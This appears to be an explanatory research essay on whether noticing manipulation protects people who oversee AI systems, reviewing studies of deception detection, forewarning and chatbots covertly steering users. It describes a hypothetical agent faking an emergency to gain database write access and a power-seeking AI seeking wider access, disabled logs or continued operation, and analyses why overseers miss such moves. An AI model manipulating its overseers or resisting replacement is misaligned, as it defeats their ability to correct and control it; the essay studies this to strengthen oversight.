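# Does recognizing manipulative intent protect human overseers from persuasive AI systems?

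## Why might noticing manipulation protect an overseer?

In human oversight of AI, people check what AI systems produce and do, and can correct or stop them. These overseers do quite different jobs. Raters compare a model's answers during training, and developers use those preferences to adjust the model. Reviewers read the code and research that AI systems write before anyone relies on it. Some overseers decide whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, may go beyond what its settings allow when it needs to. Monitors read the logs of what agents did and look for trouble.

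Overseers get much of their information about a system's work from text, often written by the system itself. For example, an AI agent doing overnight maintenance at a payments company might tell the on-call engineer that a repair keeps failing because it can only read the customer database. It asks for permission to change records as well, and adds that customers will lose data if the decision waits until morning. The engineer can agree, refuse or hold the request for a colleague. Agreeing may well be right, since agents do need access to do their work, but almost everything the engineer knows about the emergency comes from the agent requesting access.

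One hope is that an overseer in this position would notice an attempt at influence and resist it. More depends on that hope now than it did a few years ago. *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research (Clark, 2026), reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans. The conversations were about policy questions and gifts to charity, which are very different from database permissions, so the result does not show that the engineer would give in. It does make it unwise to assume that AI systems will be unpersuasive.

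### Persuasion, manipulation and secrecy

Persuasion means any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or misleading a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes much the same distinction. In its account, rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information so that proper scrutiny never takes place. The study treats coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, as a separate category. The agent's warning about lost data is a reason to hurry if it is true, but the same words are manipulation if the agent made it up.

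Many definitions of persuasion, including the one in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, also require it to be deliberate. That requirement is hard to apply to AI systems. Developers have deliberately trained models to draw particular psychological reactions from users, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). But a model that learned from raters' approval might flatter people because flattery scored well, without anything resembling a plan. It seems best to let "attempt" cover any behaviour that training has shaped towards an effect, whatever goes on inside the system. Otherwise, an overseer looking for deliberate manipulation could miss such behaviour.

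Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, which affects what an overseer gains by spotting it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, calls this the covertness thesis and considers it fairly before rejecting it. The thesis is attractive mainly because it distinguishes manipulation from related kinds of influence. When influence is in plain view, it is hard to say what went wrong if the target goes along willingly, and the case starts to look like coercion if the target goes along unwillingly.

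On this view, manipulation fails by definition if the target recognizes it. That would not necessarily protect the target, who can see the influence perfectly well and still do what it pushes them to do. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel. The guilt trip is not secret, but she still feels guilty and cancels. In Moti Gorin's example, two colleagues are up for the same promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other keeps offering drinks and praising drunkenness, and makes no secret of why. After an especially stressful event, the recovering colleague takes a drink, relapses, starts missing work and misses out on the promotion.

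The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) makes the same objection using nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to overlook. Those who think manipulation must be hidden can fall back on a weaker claim, that the influence may be open as long as the intention is hidden. This claim fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning his ruin, but it fits poorly when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager is trying to do.

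These counterexamples seem to refute the claim that manipulation must be hidden. They also suggest that recognizing manipulation should help much more against some kinds than others. Trickery needs the target to believe something false, so exposing it should remove most of its force. Pressure makes refusing unpleasant, for example through guilt or someone's displeasure, and refusing is still unpleasant after the target recognizes the tactic. In a medical case quoted in the encyclopedia, a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient is unconvinced and could refuse, but finds refusing awkward. Similarly, an engineer who suspects a false deadline can check the backups, but one who recognizes a guilt trip still has to say no while feeling guilty.

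### What changes when a tactic looks like a tactic

The best-known account of what noticing does comes from consumer research, where Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. In the abstract, reprinted in Oxford University Press' *Research Insights 10.1 The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, they criticize theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and about how to cope with them. In the model, people use these beliefs, called persuasion knowledge, alongside what they know about the topic and the particular persuader, and they pursue their own goals in the exchange instead of just absorbing the message.

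The model's central claim is that a remark takes on a different meaning when the listener recognizes it as a persuasion tactic, which Friestad and Wright call a "change of meaning". Suppose a car salesman mentions that another buyer is coming at four o'clock. The customer may at first take this as information about demand for the car. Once she sees it as a way of hurrying the sale, she treats it as information about the salesman.

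Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, give the example of a restaurant listing with no hygiene grade. People take the gap for an oversight or a glitch unless they have the persuasion knowledge to see why a restaurant might leave the grade out, in which case they take it as a bad sign. In their experiments, people rated the restaurant lower, and were more likely to remember that the grade was missing, when it was missing from a conversation rather than from an ordinary listing. The effect persisted when the Google Assistant replaced the human host. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that people wonder why a speaker left something out even when the speaker is a machine.

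People do not always make the inference unprompted, though. Economic theory predicts that buyers will assume the worst about anything a seller holds back, so audiences should be suspicious of films that studios release without showing them to critics first. But Gurney and colleagues cite a study in which such films did significantly better at the box office than films of similar quality that critics had reviewed.

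The model also allows for people to recognise a persuasion attempt and still be persuaded, as when a shopper recognises a sales pitch but still wants the shoes. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* explains that persuasion knowledge comes into play only after a person recognises an attempt, and the person then decides whether to resist or be persuaded. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* similarly says that the change of meaning may lead to resistance. How much resistance recognition adds on average has to be measured, and the measurements come mostly from advertising. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) finds that the field is strongest on traditional advertising and still lacks enough theory to explain the effects it has observed.

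### The case for protection at its strongest

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) makes a more ambitious argument, based on evolution. Humans depend on what others tell them, but the interests of speakers and listeners rarely coincide exactly. A speaker benefits from producing the desired effect on the listener, whether or not the message is true. If listeners had no defence, communication would often harm them more than it helped them. Since people communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that they must be able to calibrate their trust well enough to benefit from listening. They call the abilities behind this epistemic vigilance, and they treat it as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people don't fear collision but still track the paths of others, mostly without being aware of it, and watch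 more closely when someone moves erratically.

People seem less likely to believe a statement before checking it when its falsity would matter to them, which helps the case for overseers, whose job gives them a reason to care. An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had suggested that people believe first and check later. The experimenters taught participants made-up facts about Hopi words, for instance that a monishna is a star, and then signalled whether each was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a monishna is. When later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared.

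Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, made the evolutionary argument more bluntly in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said communication must benefit both sides on average, or senders would stop sending and receivers would stop listening. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to help them find something, because they have little reason to trust one another's signals. Humans accept far more information than other apes, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check it. Some later research fits this account, including a finding reported in the survey of the field in *Under the Influence* (2026) that a model of near-ideal reasoning about an adviser's mind best describes how far people take advice. But the survey also lists work on inferences that speakers can exploit because listeners are not vigilant about those inferences.

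The argument has a step for AI that it lacks for advertising. A system that sought freedom or power would eventually need a person to do something for it, such as widen its access, switch off a log or keep it running past its planned replacement. These are self-serving requests, meaning they would benefit the system itself, and they sound strange coming from software. People resist a message most when it clashes with what they already believe. So even after months of pleasant and useful conversation, the system would have to make a conspicuous request to someone whose job is to be suspicious and who can usually ask a colleague before answering.

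This is a good argument, and it probably rules out the view that any fluent machine can easily manipulate overseers, but it has gaps. The evolutionary part shows that listening to others is beneficial on average, which is compatible with rare but very harmful mistakes, and oversight exists largely to prevent those. It also concerns minds that evolved among human speakers. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) proposes that AI-written text may fail to trigger people's checks on the source, while imitating scientific prose well enough to pass their checks on the content. That is a conjecture, and the Google Assistant experiment counts somewhat against it. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites evidence that people apply vigilance to AI unevenly, trusting it more when it seems neutral and often becoming less vigilant when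 its answers are fluent.

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that there was no need to worry about AI persuasion, while admitting to knowing little about language models. Mercier's main reason was that most people never read most of what others write to persuade them. That may apply to propaganda, but it doesn't apply to overseers, because their job is to read what the system writes.

The step about odd requests also has a weakness. A system trying to gain power may ask for something that routine work also requires, such as write access to a database for maintenance, so the request may not sound odd.

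### Four links in a chain

For recognition to protect an overseer, four things have to go right:

1. The influence leaves a sign that a person could see.
2. The overseer notices the sign.
3. The overseer works out what the influence is for.
4. The overseer acts differently as a result.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Visible signs may be missing or misleading. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block studied seemingly harmless questions that change what people later do, often without their awareness. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind. The filmgoers could see that there were no reviews, but too few of them drew any conclusion from it. Othello knows that Iago is advising him but is wrong about why. Janice saw what was happening, including what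 her father wanted, and still stayed at home.

Early results on AI persuaders do not settle whether people who recognize persuasive intent act on that knowledge. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces persuasion, but in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a disclosure changed people's ratings of the chatbot more clearly than it changed their attitudes.

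The more links the chain has, the less often all of them will hold. If each of the four links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are illustrative, not estimates. For the chain to hold 90% of the time, each link would have to hold about 97% of the time. One weak link would also make the chain unreliable, since with three links at 95% and one at 40%, it would hold only about 34% of the time.

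The assumption that the links are independent is convenient but very likely false. A crude plea might be easy to notice, interpret and refuse, so the links tend to hold or fail together. If each link holds 80% of the time, the whole chain could hold as often as 80% of the time if the failures always coincided, or as rarely as 20% if they never did. Even when the chain breaks, the AI may not succeed. The engineer might suspect nothing and still turn the request down because company policy forbids changes to the database at night.

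## How often do people notice that they are being manipulated?

Much of what psychologists know about noticing manipulation while it is happening comes from research on lying. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch recordings of people lying or telling the truth and judge which they are doing. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), combined the results for more than 24,000 judges working without special aids or training. On average the judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

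The judges accepted 61% of the truths, so they called 39% of the truths deceptive, compared with 47% of the lies. Their accusations were therefore a poor guide to who was lying. Such results depend on a judge's sensitivity, or how well they can tell lies from truths, and their threshold, or how much suspicion they need before calling something a lie. A judge who lowers the threshold catches more lies but also accuses more honest people. Only better sensitivity reduces both kinds of mistake. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people whose work involves judging honesty, such as police officers, did no better than anyone else, so such work does not seem to improve sensitivity.

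The experiments may have made lies unusually hard to detect, because the speakers were often lying at the experimenter's request and had little to lose if caught. But they also made detection easier by telling the judges that some of the speakers would be lying. An on-call engineer who gets a request for database access has not been warned that it might be a trick.

That difference matters a great deal in the communication researcher Timothy Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014). Levine argues that people ordinarily take what they hear as honest without considering the alternative, and that this is sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time. Sperber and colleagues describe the mechanism differently, since they think people keep track of speakers' reliability constantly, if mostly without awareness. But on both accounts people look harder once something seems wrong. Levine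 lists the kinds of thing that can trigger suspicion:

- The speaker seems to have a motive to deceive.
- The speaker's manner seems dishonest.
- The message does not hang together.
- The message conflicts with something the listener knows.
- Someone else warns the listener.

A weak trigger has no effect. A stronger one makes the listener suspicious enough to start weighing evidence, but the listener needs still more evidence to conclude that the speaker lied.

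Several of these triggers are likely to be weak when an AI agent writes to an engineer at night. Text reveals little about the writer's manner, and the engineer may not think of maintenance software as having motives. The engineer also might not notice that a claim is false, because most of what they know about the emergency comes from the agent. That leaves warnings from other people and the engineer's routine checks.

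People do find out about lies, but often too late to help an overseer, such as an engineer who has already granted access. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered. The students had mostly learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often days, weeks or months after the lie.

### The person in the conversation

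Manipulation often involves no lie, in which case the listener has to work out what the speaker wants. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani studied this in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), using encounters between shoppers and salespeople. They expected people's success to depend on how easily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. A salesperson's compliment suggests a motive much more readily when the customer is still deciding whether to buy than after the customer has paid.

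Customers and uninvolved observers both took the salesperson's motive into account when it was obvious. When it was less obvious, customers busy with the exchange inferred it less often than observers with attention to spare, and thought the salesperson more sincere. Campbell and Kirmani argue that this is because inferring a motive takes additional thought. Taking a compliment at face value is easier than asking what the speaker gains from it, especially while working out what to say next.

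An overseer talking to the AI system is in the customer's position. The engineer has to read error messages, think about the customers and compose replies while deciding whether to grant the request. A colleague who reads the same exchange the next morning has more attention left for the agent's motives. Bond and DePaulo's results are consistent with this, since people tended to regard those they were interacting with as honest. So the same engineer might well miss something as an approver that they would catch as a monitor. But a colleague working from a transcript can't ask the agent questions, and a good question may expose a story that looks fine in writing.

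None of this matters much when a request is blatant. If an agent asked the engineer to stop the company from replacing it, the engineer would probably think of the motive no matter how busy the night was. Being busy is more dangerous when routine work could also explain the request.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot

For AI systems, the most detailed measurement comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. The experimenters randomly designated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored and did not tell participants this at the outset. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the rest on average, and a person choosing at random would have picked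 one about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot that also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the remaining three conditions, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In one of these, participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. In another, the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

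| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
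| Persuading chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People chose a sponsored book about as often with a chatbot as with a search engine, but the share who did so more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues tested five leading models from different developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them within any condition, so the effect is evidently not specific to one company's product.

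After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the proportion of named books that were sponsored, averaged over everyone in the condition, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. So a score of 17.9% could in principle mean that most people noticed something but named the wrong books, or that few people noticed anything.

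Most people did not notice that the chatbot was biased. Of those who talked to the openly persuading chatbot, 22.3% reported any bias, compared with 14.6% when the chatbot hid its intent. People who reported bias could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting, with 80.1% accuracy when it persuaded openly and 68.0% when it hid its intent.

Even these low rates may slightly overstate how often people notice manipulation. Dividing the search engine's detection score by the accuracy of those who reported bias (24.4%) implies that about 12% of its users reported some, and the same calculation gives about 10% for the neutral chatbot. These people named sponsored books little more often than chance would predict, so many of them were probably guessing. Some of the 14.6% who reported bias in the chatbot that hid its intent may have been guessing too. The question also mentioned bias, a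 hint people don't get in ordinary conversation.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that influence greatly exceeded detection in all three persuasion conditions. The results clearly support this for the openly persuading chatbot, which led about 34 more people per hundred to choose a sponsored book than the neutral chatbot did, while 22 per hundred reported bias. The chatbot that hid its intent produced about 14 extra sponsored choices per hundred, and about 15 people per hundred reported bias. Influence does not exceed detection on that comparison, though many of the people who reported bias may not have been the ones the chatbot influenced.

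#### Why the steering was hard to see

Anyone looking for outright false claims in the conversations would have found few. The models praised sponsored books heavily, but the strongest predictors of a participant choosing one were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. The experimenters did not control which strategies the models used, so some other feature of the conversations might explain this link. If the link is causal, much of the influence came from differences between descriptions that might each have seemed reasonable. To notice this, a participant would have had to compare how the chatbot treated several books while also trying to choose one.

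Detection accuracy was only 35.1% even in the group that received warnings and labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some people may also have made the connection but not regarded openly labelled promotion as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew. The first explanation is more worrying for oversight, because it would mean that overseers can know a relevant fact about a system and still fail to use it when reading the system's output.

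The labels did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence either. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a small increase to a fall of about 12 points, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. The two groups were also recruited in different months, January and February. Hiding the intent, by contrast, clearly reduced the chatbot's influence.

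#### After the truth came out

Before learning what the experiment was about, participants could keep their book or swap it for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The experimenters then told everyone about the sponsorship, including which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with the search engine. The fall was as large among people who had seen warnings and labels as among people who hadn't, which suggests that even those who had seen them learned something new from the debriefing.

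Salvi and colleagues seem to go too far in taking the small changes as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. About two-thirds of participants had already taken a dollar instead of a book, although the books cost $7.40 on average, so most of them were not very attached to their choice. The second decision also offered no chance to pick a different book, so someone who now wished they had chosen another novel might still have preferred the one they had to a dollar. Still, learning about the manipulation afterwards reversed few decisions when the only alternative to keeping the book was a small payment.

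Choosing a novel is also very different from approving database access. The participants had little at stake, the session took about 11 minutes, and nobody had asked them to look out for bias. An overseer has more reason to check, and probably would if Sperber and colleagues are right that people scrutinize claims more closely when the claims matter to them. The 22.3% figure is therefore a better guide to what people notice when they are absorbed in a task than to what a trained monitor would find.

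### Advisers with hidden incentives

Two other experiments gave chatbots goals that were plainly bad for the people they were advising. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

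A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative assistant had a hidden incentive to promote one of the harmful options, and a third assistant had the same incentive plus a list of established manipulation tactics. In the purchasing decisions, participants shifted towards a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral assistant, 61.4% with the manipulative assistant and 59.6% with the assistant that had the list. The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant, but the detailed results give 28.3%. In the emotional decisions, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%, in the same order.

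The experimenters asked participants for their overall impressions, without asking whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, and counted those who mentioned signs of influence. In the purchasing group, 13.2% did so after talking to the manipulative assistant and 28.9% after talking to the version with the list of tactics. In the emotional group, the figures were 8.1% and 9.8%, respectively. The groups were small, and in total 23 of the 154 people who had talked to either manipulative assistant mentioned signs of influence, or about 15%.

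This probably understates how many people were suspicious, since a person can have doubts and not write them down. Sabour and colleagues also infer that people were largely unaware because between 76% and 87% of those in the manipulative conditions found the assistant helpful. That is weaker evidence, because people can find a salesman helpful while knowing he wants to sell them something. Still, commenting without being prompted is close to what overseers need to do, since they usually have to raise the alarm before anyone asks.

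The comments don't show how well the suspicious participants understood the assistant. One comment that counted as suspicion was that the assistant "seemed to have an ulterior motive". Someone could write that without knowing which option the assistant was promoting or why. Similarly, an engineer might feel vaguely uneasy about the agent without suspecting that it is trying to keep its new permissions after the repair.

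*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a classification of the ways chatbots can manipulate people emotionally, along with a larger experiment on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants picked an everyday question about a subject such as money, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it, extracting unnecessary personal details or encouraging spending. Others had a hidden incentive meant to benefit the user, such as encouraging support from other people, and control versions had none. Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

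Harmful incentives moved people about 10 points in the intended direction on average, whether or not the chatbot used personal information about them. Beneficial incentives did not measurably move people in the intended direction. If people had sensed when advice was against their interests and discounted it, the harmful incentives should have had less effect than the beneficial ones, provided the two were otherwise comparable. They probably were not, because people may already have agreed with the beneficial messages and had little room to move, as Shen and colleagues point out. Individual results also varied widely, so most people did not necessarily move by about 10 points.

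Shen and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask participants how manipulative the chatbot had seemed and whether it had been pushing towards a harmful or a beneficial decision. They report the changes in belief but not those answers, so the experiment shows that hidden incentives influenced people but not how many noticed the manipulation.

Two trained outside readers rated a small sample of the conversations, and the comparison of their ratings covered 17. On a five-point scale for how far the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive, conversations with a manipulative chatbot averaged 4.54 and control conversations averaged 1.42. The readers agreed well on these scores but much less on particular tactics, giving the same label to only 55% of the 98 turns they both rated. Apparently, they found it easier to tell that the chatbot was pursuing a hidden incentive than to identify the tactics it was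 using.

These readers had training, knew what to look for and did not have to take part in the conversation while judging it. The study doesn't show how much each advantage helped, but a monitor can have any of them, and they are hard to give to someone in the middle of a conversation. Finding manipulation in a transcript also doesn't show whether it worked. Shen and colleagues scored the conversations with several existing automated methods for judging manipulation and deception, and most of the scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved.

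### Seeing manipulation where there is none

An overseer who suspected everything would be useless, and some people do see manipulation that isn't there. In *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, Khon, Johnson and Hang ran five studies in which 1,333 people read descriptions of real and dubious marketing tactics and judged how common or effective they were. People with a stronger desire to make sense of the world believed more in the real tactics, and their belief in the dubious ones was higher by almost as much.

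Ability had a different effect. In one of the studies, participants took either a test of reading people's mental states from their eyes or a test of abstract reasoning. On both tests, people with higher scores believed less in dubious tactics, but their belief in real ones was not detectably different. The evidence is thin because one of the two results only just reached statistical significance. Participants were also judging marketing in general, which may not predict who would notice manipulation as it happens.

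Still, the pattern fits the distinction between threshold and sensitivity. Wanting to find hidden purposes seems to lower a person's threshold, so they see manipulation more readily whether or not it is there. Skill seems to improve sensitivity, the ability to tell real tactics from imaginary ones. If that carries over to oversight, a company that only urges its engineers to be more suspicious should expect them to block more good requests as well as more bad ones.

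The chatbot experiments suggest that false alarms also depend on how researchers ask. Of the 79 people who talked to Sabour and colleagues' neutral assistant, only one volunteered a suspicion that it was influencing them. When Salvi and colleagues asked directly about bias, roughly one in ten users of the search engine and the neutral chatbot said yes. These users were partly right, because both systems put sponsored books first, but most of the books they named were not sponsored. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so the way researchers asked may not explain the whole gap.

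A false alarm could lead the engineer to refuse a legitimate request and leave a failed repair until morning. When nearly all requests are legitimate, even a low false alarm rate could produce more false alarms than there are real attempts at manipulation.

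## How much does recognition strengthen resistance to human persuaders?

Forewarning experiments offer a way to estimate how much it helps the on-call engineer to notice that the agent is trying to influence them. Researchers tell some participants beforehand that a message will try to persuade them, and give others the same message without the warning. They then compare how much the message changed each group's views.

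Telling people a speaker's aim is an imperfect substitute for letting them notice it. The warning comes from an experimenter, so participants have little reason to doubt it, and it comes before the message has had any effect. People who work out the aim themselves will often be less sure of it and will already have taken in part of the message. Forewarning therefore probably helps more than recognition usually does, although people might take their own suspicions more seriously than a warning on a questionnaire.

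### What a warning achieves

Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) combined the results of several decades of these experiments. In 17 of the studies, participants received a message that argued against their own view and then reported their attitudes. Warnings cut persuasion by 0.38 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average). Warned participants were persuaded less than unwarned ones in 14 of the 17 studies, but the difference ranged from almost nothing to more than 1.5 standard deviations.

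The content of the warning hardly mattered. Warnings that said only that the message was meant to change people's minds cut persuasion by 0.45. Warnings that gave the message's topic and position without mentioning any intent to persuade cut it by 0.42. So an overseer may benefit from knowing that a system has an agenda even without knowing what it is. But the messages in these experiments argued openly for a conclusion, so participants soon found out what they were resisting. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot could promote a book less openly, just by describing competing books without enthusiasm.

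Warnings did not usually cancel the message's effect. Across seven studies, people who received both a warning and a message ended up on average 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who received neither, though the results varied so much that the true figure could be zero. In Fukada's experiment, which illustrates the usual pattern, warned participants were 0.54 standard deviations less favourable to the message's position than unwarned ones, but still 0.85 more favourable than people who saw no message. The warning therefore removed roughly two-fifths of the message's effect.

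### When people resist

Six of the experiments varied how much the topic mattered to participants. In several of them, students learned that their university was considering an unwelcome policy, such as compulsory comprehensive exams, which would start either right away or in the distant future. Warnings cut persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered and by 0.01 when it didn't. The results for important topics ranged from 0.17 to 2.70, and in one experiment the warning helped more on the topic that mattered less. Caring about the topic usually seems to make warnings more effective, but 0.92 is a poor forecast of the effect in any particular workplace.

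This is more encouraging for the engineer, who presumably cares what happens to the customer database, than for a rater who is comparing the two-hundredth pair of answers that day and may not care much which one wins.

Resistance also required some thought. In three studies, participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning stopped working. Time to think helped people who had a reason to use it, though it did not guarantee resistance. In three experiments on topics that participants cared about, a wait of two to ten minutes between warning and message increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations. An engineer who is reading error messages and has been told that the decision can't wait has neither the free attention nor the time to think.

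An effect of about 0.4 is modest. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average warned person is less persuaded than about 66% of unwarned people, and a randomly chosen warned person is less persuaded than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 61% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the warning did nothing.

The table below shows how this would affect decisions, assuming that each engineer approves a request once their attitude towards it passes some fixed point and that a warning moves everyone's attitude by the same amount.

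| Engineers who would approve without a warning | With a warning effect of 0.4 | With a warning effect of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 47% |
| 50% | 34% | 18% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% |

If a manipulative request would persuade half of all engineers, a typical warning would still leave about a third granting it. Even the much larger effect for topics people care about would leave nearly one in five granting it. These figures are illustrative, and warnings may change real decisions less than they change attitudes, but they show why an average effect that is respectable in psychology research can be inadequate as a safeguard.

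#### Giving way in advance

Warnings had the opposite effect when experimenters asked for people's views before the message arrived. Across 20 studies, participants expecting a message moved 0.37 standard deviations towards its position. They moved 0.71 when they expected it to come from an expert and not at all when they expected it to come from someone like themselves. The shift was 0.88 when participants heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive, and 0.34 when only the experimenter told them it was persuasive.

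Wood and Quinn suggest that people avoid feeling gullible by shifting toward a speaker's position before they hear the message. Someone who expects to lose an argument can concede early and need not feel talked into anything. The details fit this explanation quite well. The shift disappeared when the experimenters cancelled the message, and it persisted when participants were distracted, so it doesn't seem to involve much thought about the topic. It also reversed on topics that participants cared about. However, studies with expert speakers tended to differ from the others in several ways at once, so it is hard to know how much expertise contributed.

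On average, warned people resisted the message once they received it, so any concessions they made beforehand may not matter for most oversight. Those concessions could matter if a reviewer has to record a first impression before reading the argument from a system with a reputation for being right.

### Three routes to resistance

Researchers usually describe three ways people resist a persuasion attempt they have recognized: they argue back, give the source less weight, or resist because they want to stay free.

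Counterarguing means looking for reasons why a message is wrong. People who are warned that someone is about to challenge their view recall their reasons for holding it and think of likely objections. When the message arrives, they read it more critically and weigh its arguments against the ones they already have in mind. An engineer who counterargues might ask why this repair needs permission to change records when earlier repairs did not, or whether a delay would really cause data loss. Counterarguing takes attention, motivation and knowledge of the subject.

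Wood and Quinn's results suggest that warnings work mainly by prompting people to counterargue. Warnings worked best when people had a reason to think and failed when they were distracted. Participants who wrote down their thoughts between the warning and the message showed strong resistance, and in two of the three such studies they ended up further from the message's position than people who had never seen the message.

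Discounting the source is much easier, because people can give a message less weight based on who sent it, without examining its arguments. Theories of persuasion predict that people rely more on such shortcuts when they lack the time or the will to think, so discounting might still protect an engineer who is too busy to argue back. But it weakens the agent's sound arguments along with its manipulative ones, and an engineer who ignored everything the agent wrote would have almost no information on which to base a decision.

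Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, is the urge to resist when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. It should require little thought about the topic, since a person can resent being pushed without knowing whether the pusher is right. Two findings suggest that reactance did not cause most of the resistance. Warnings that announced an intent to persuade worked no better than those that gave only a topic and position, and distraction weakened resistance more than reactance would predict. But few of the experiments measured whether people felt that their freedom was under threat, so Wood and Quinn treat the question as unsettled. In Fukada's experiment, people who knew of the persuasive intent did report more concern about others manipulating their opinions.

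Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, also studied bolstering one's own attitude, responding with negative emotion and asserting confidence in one's view. In *Comparing the impact of explicit and implicit resistance induction strategies* (2014), reminding people of a time when someone had tried to influence them worked as well as an explicit warning and took less mental effort.

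The forewarning results may not carry over to oversight, because the experiments used messages that contradicted what participants already believed, which gave them a position to defend. An engineer asked to grant database permissions may have had no opinion about them until the request arrived, and would then have little to reinforce and think of fewer objections.

The other problem is that people defending a view are not necessarily judging arguments better. Wood and Quinn found no sign that the strength of a message's arguments changed how much warnings helped people resist it, though they had too few studies to rule out a difference. If warned people resist good arguments as readily as bad ones, a warning mostly makes them more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart.

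### When people recognize a tactic and trust it anyway

Advertising research examines what happens when people think about an advertiser's motives and methods, with or without a warning. Eisend and Tarrahi (2021), in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, reviewed more than 25 years of work on the persuasion knowledge model. In most studies, persuasion knowledge made people do more to cope with a persuasion attempt and judge the marketer's actions less favorably, but the results varied considerably.

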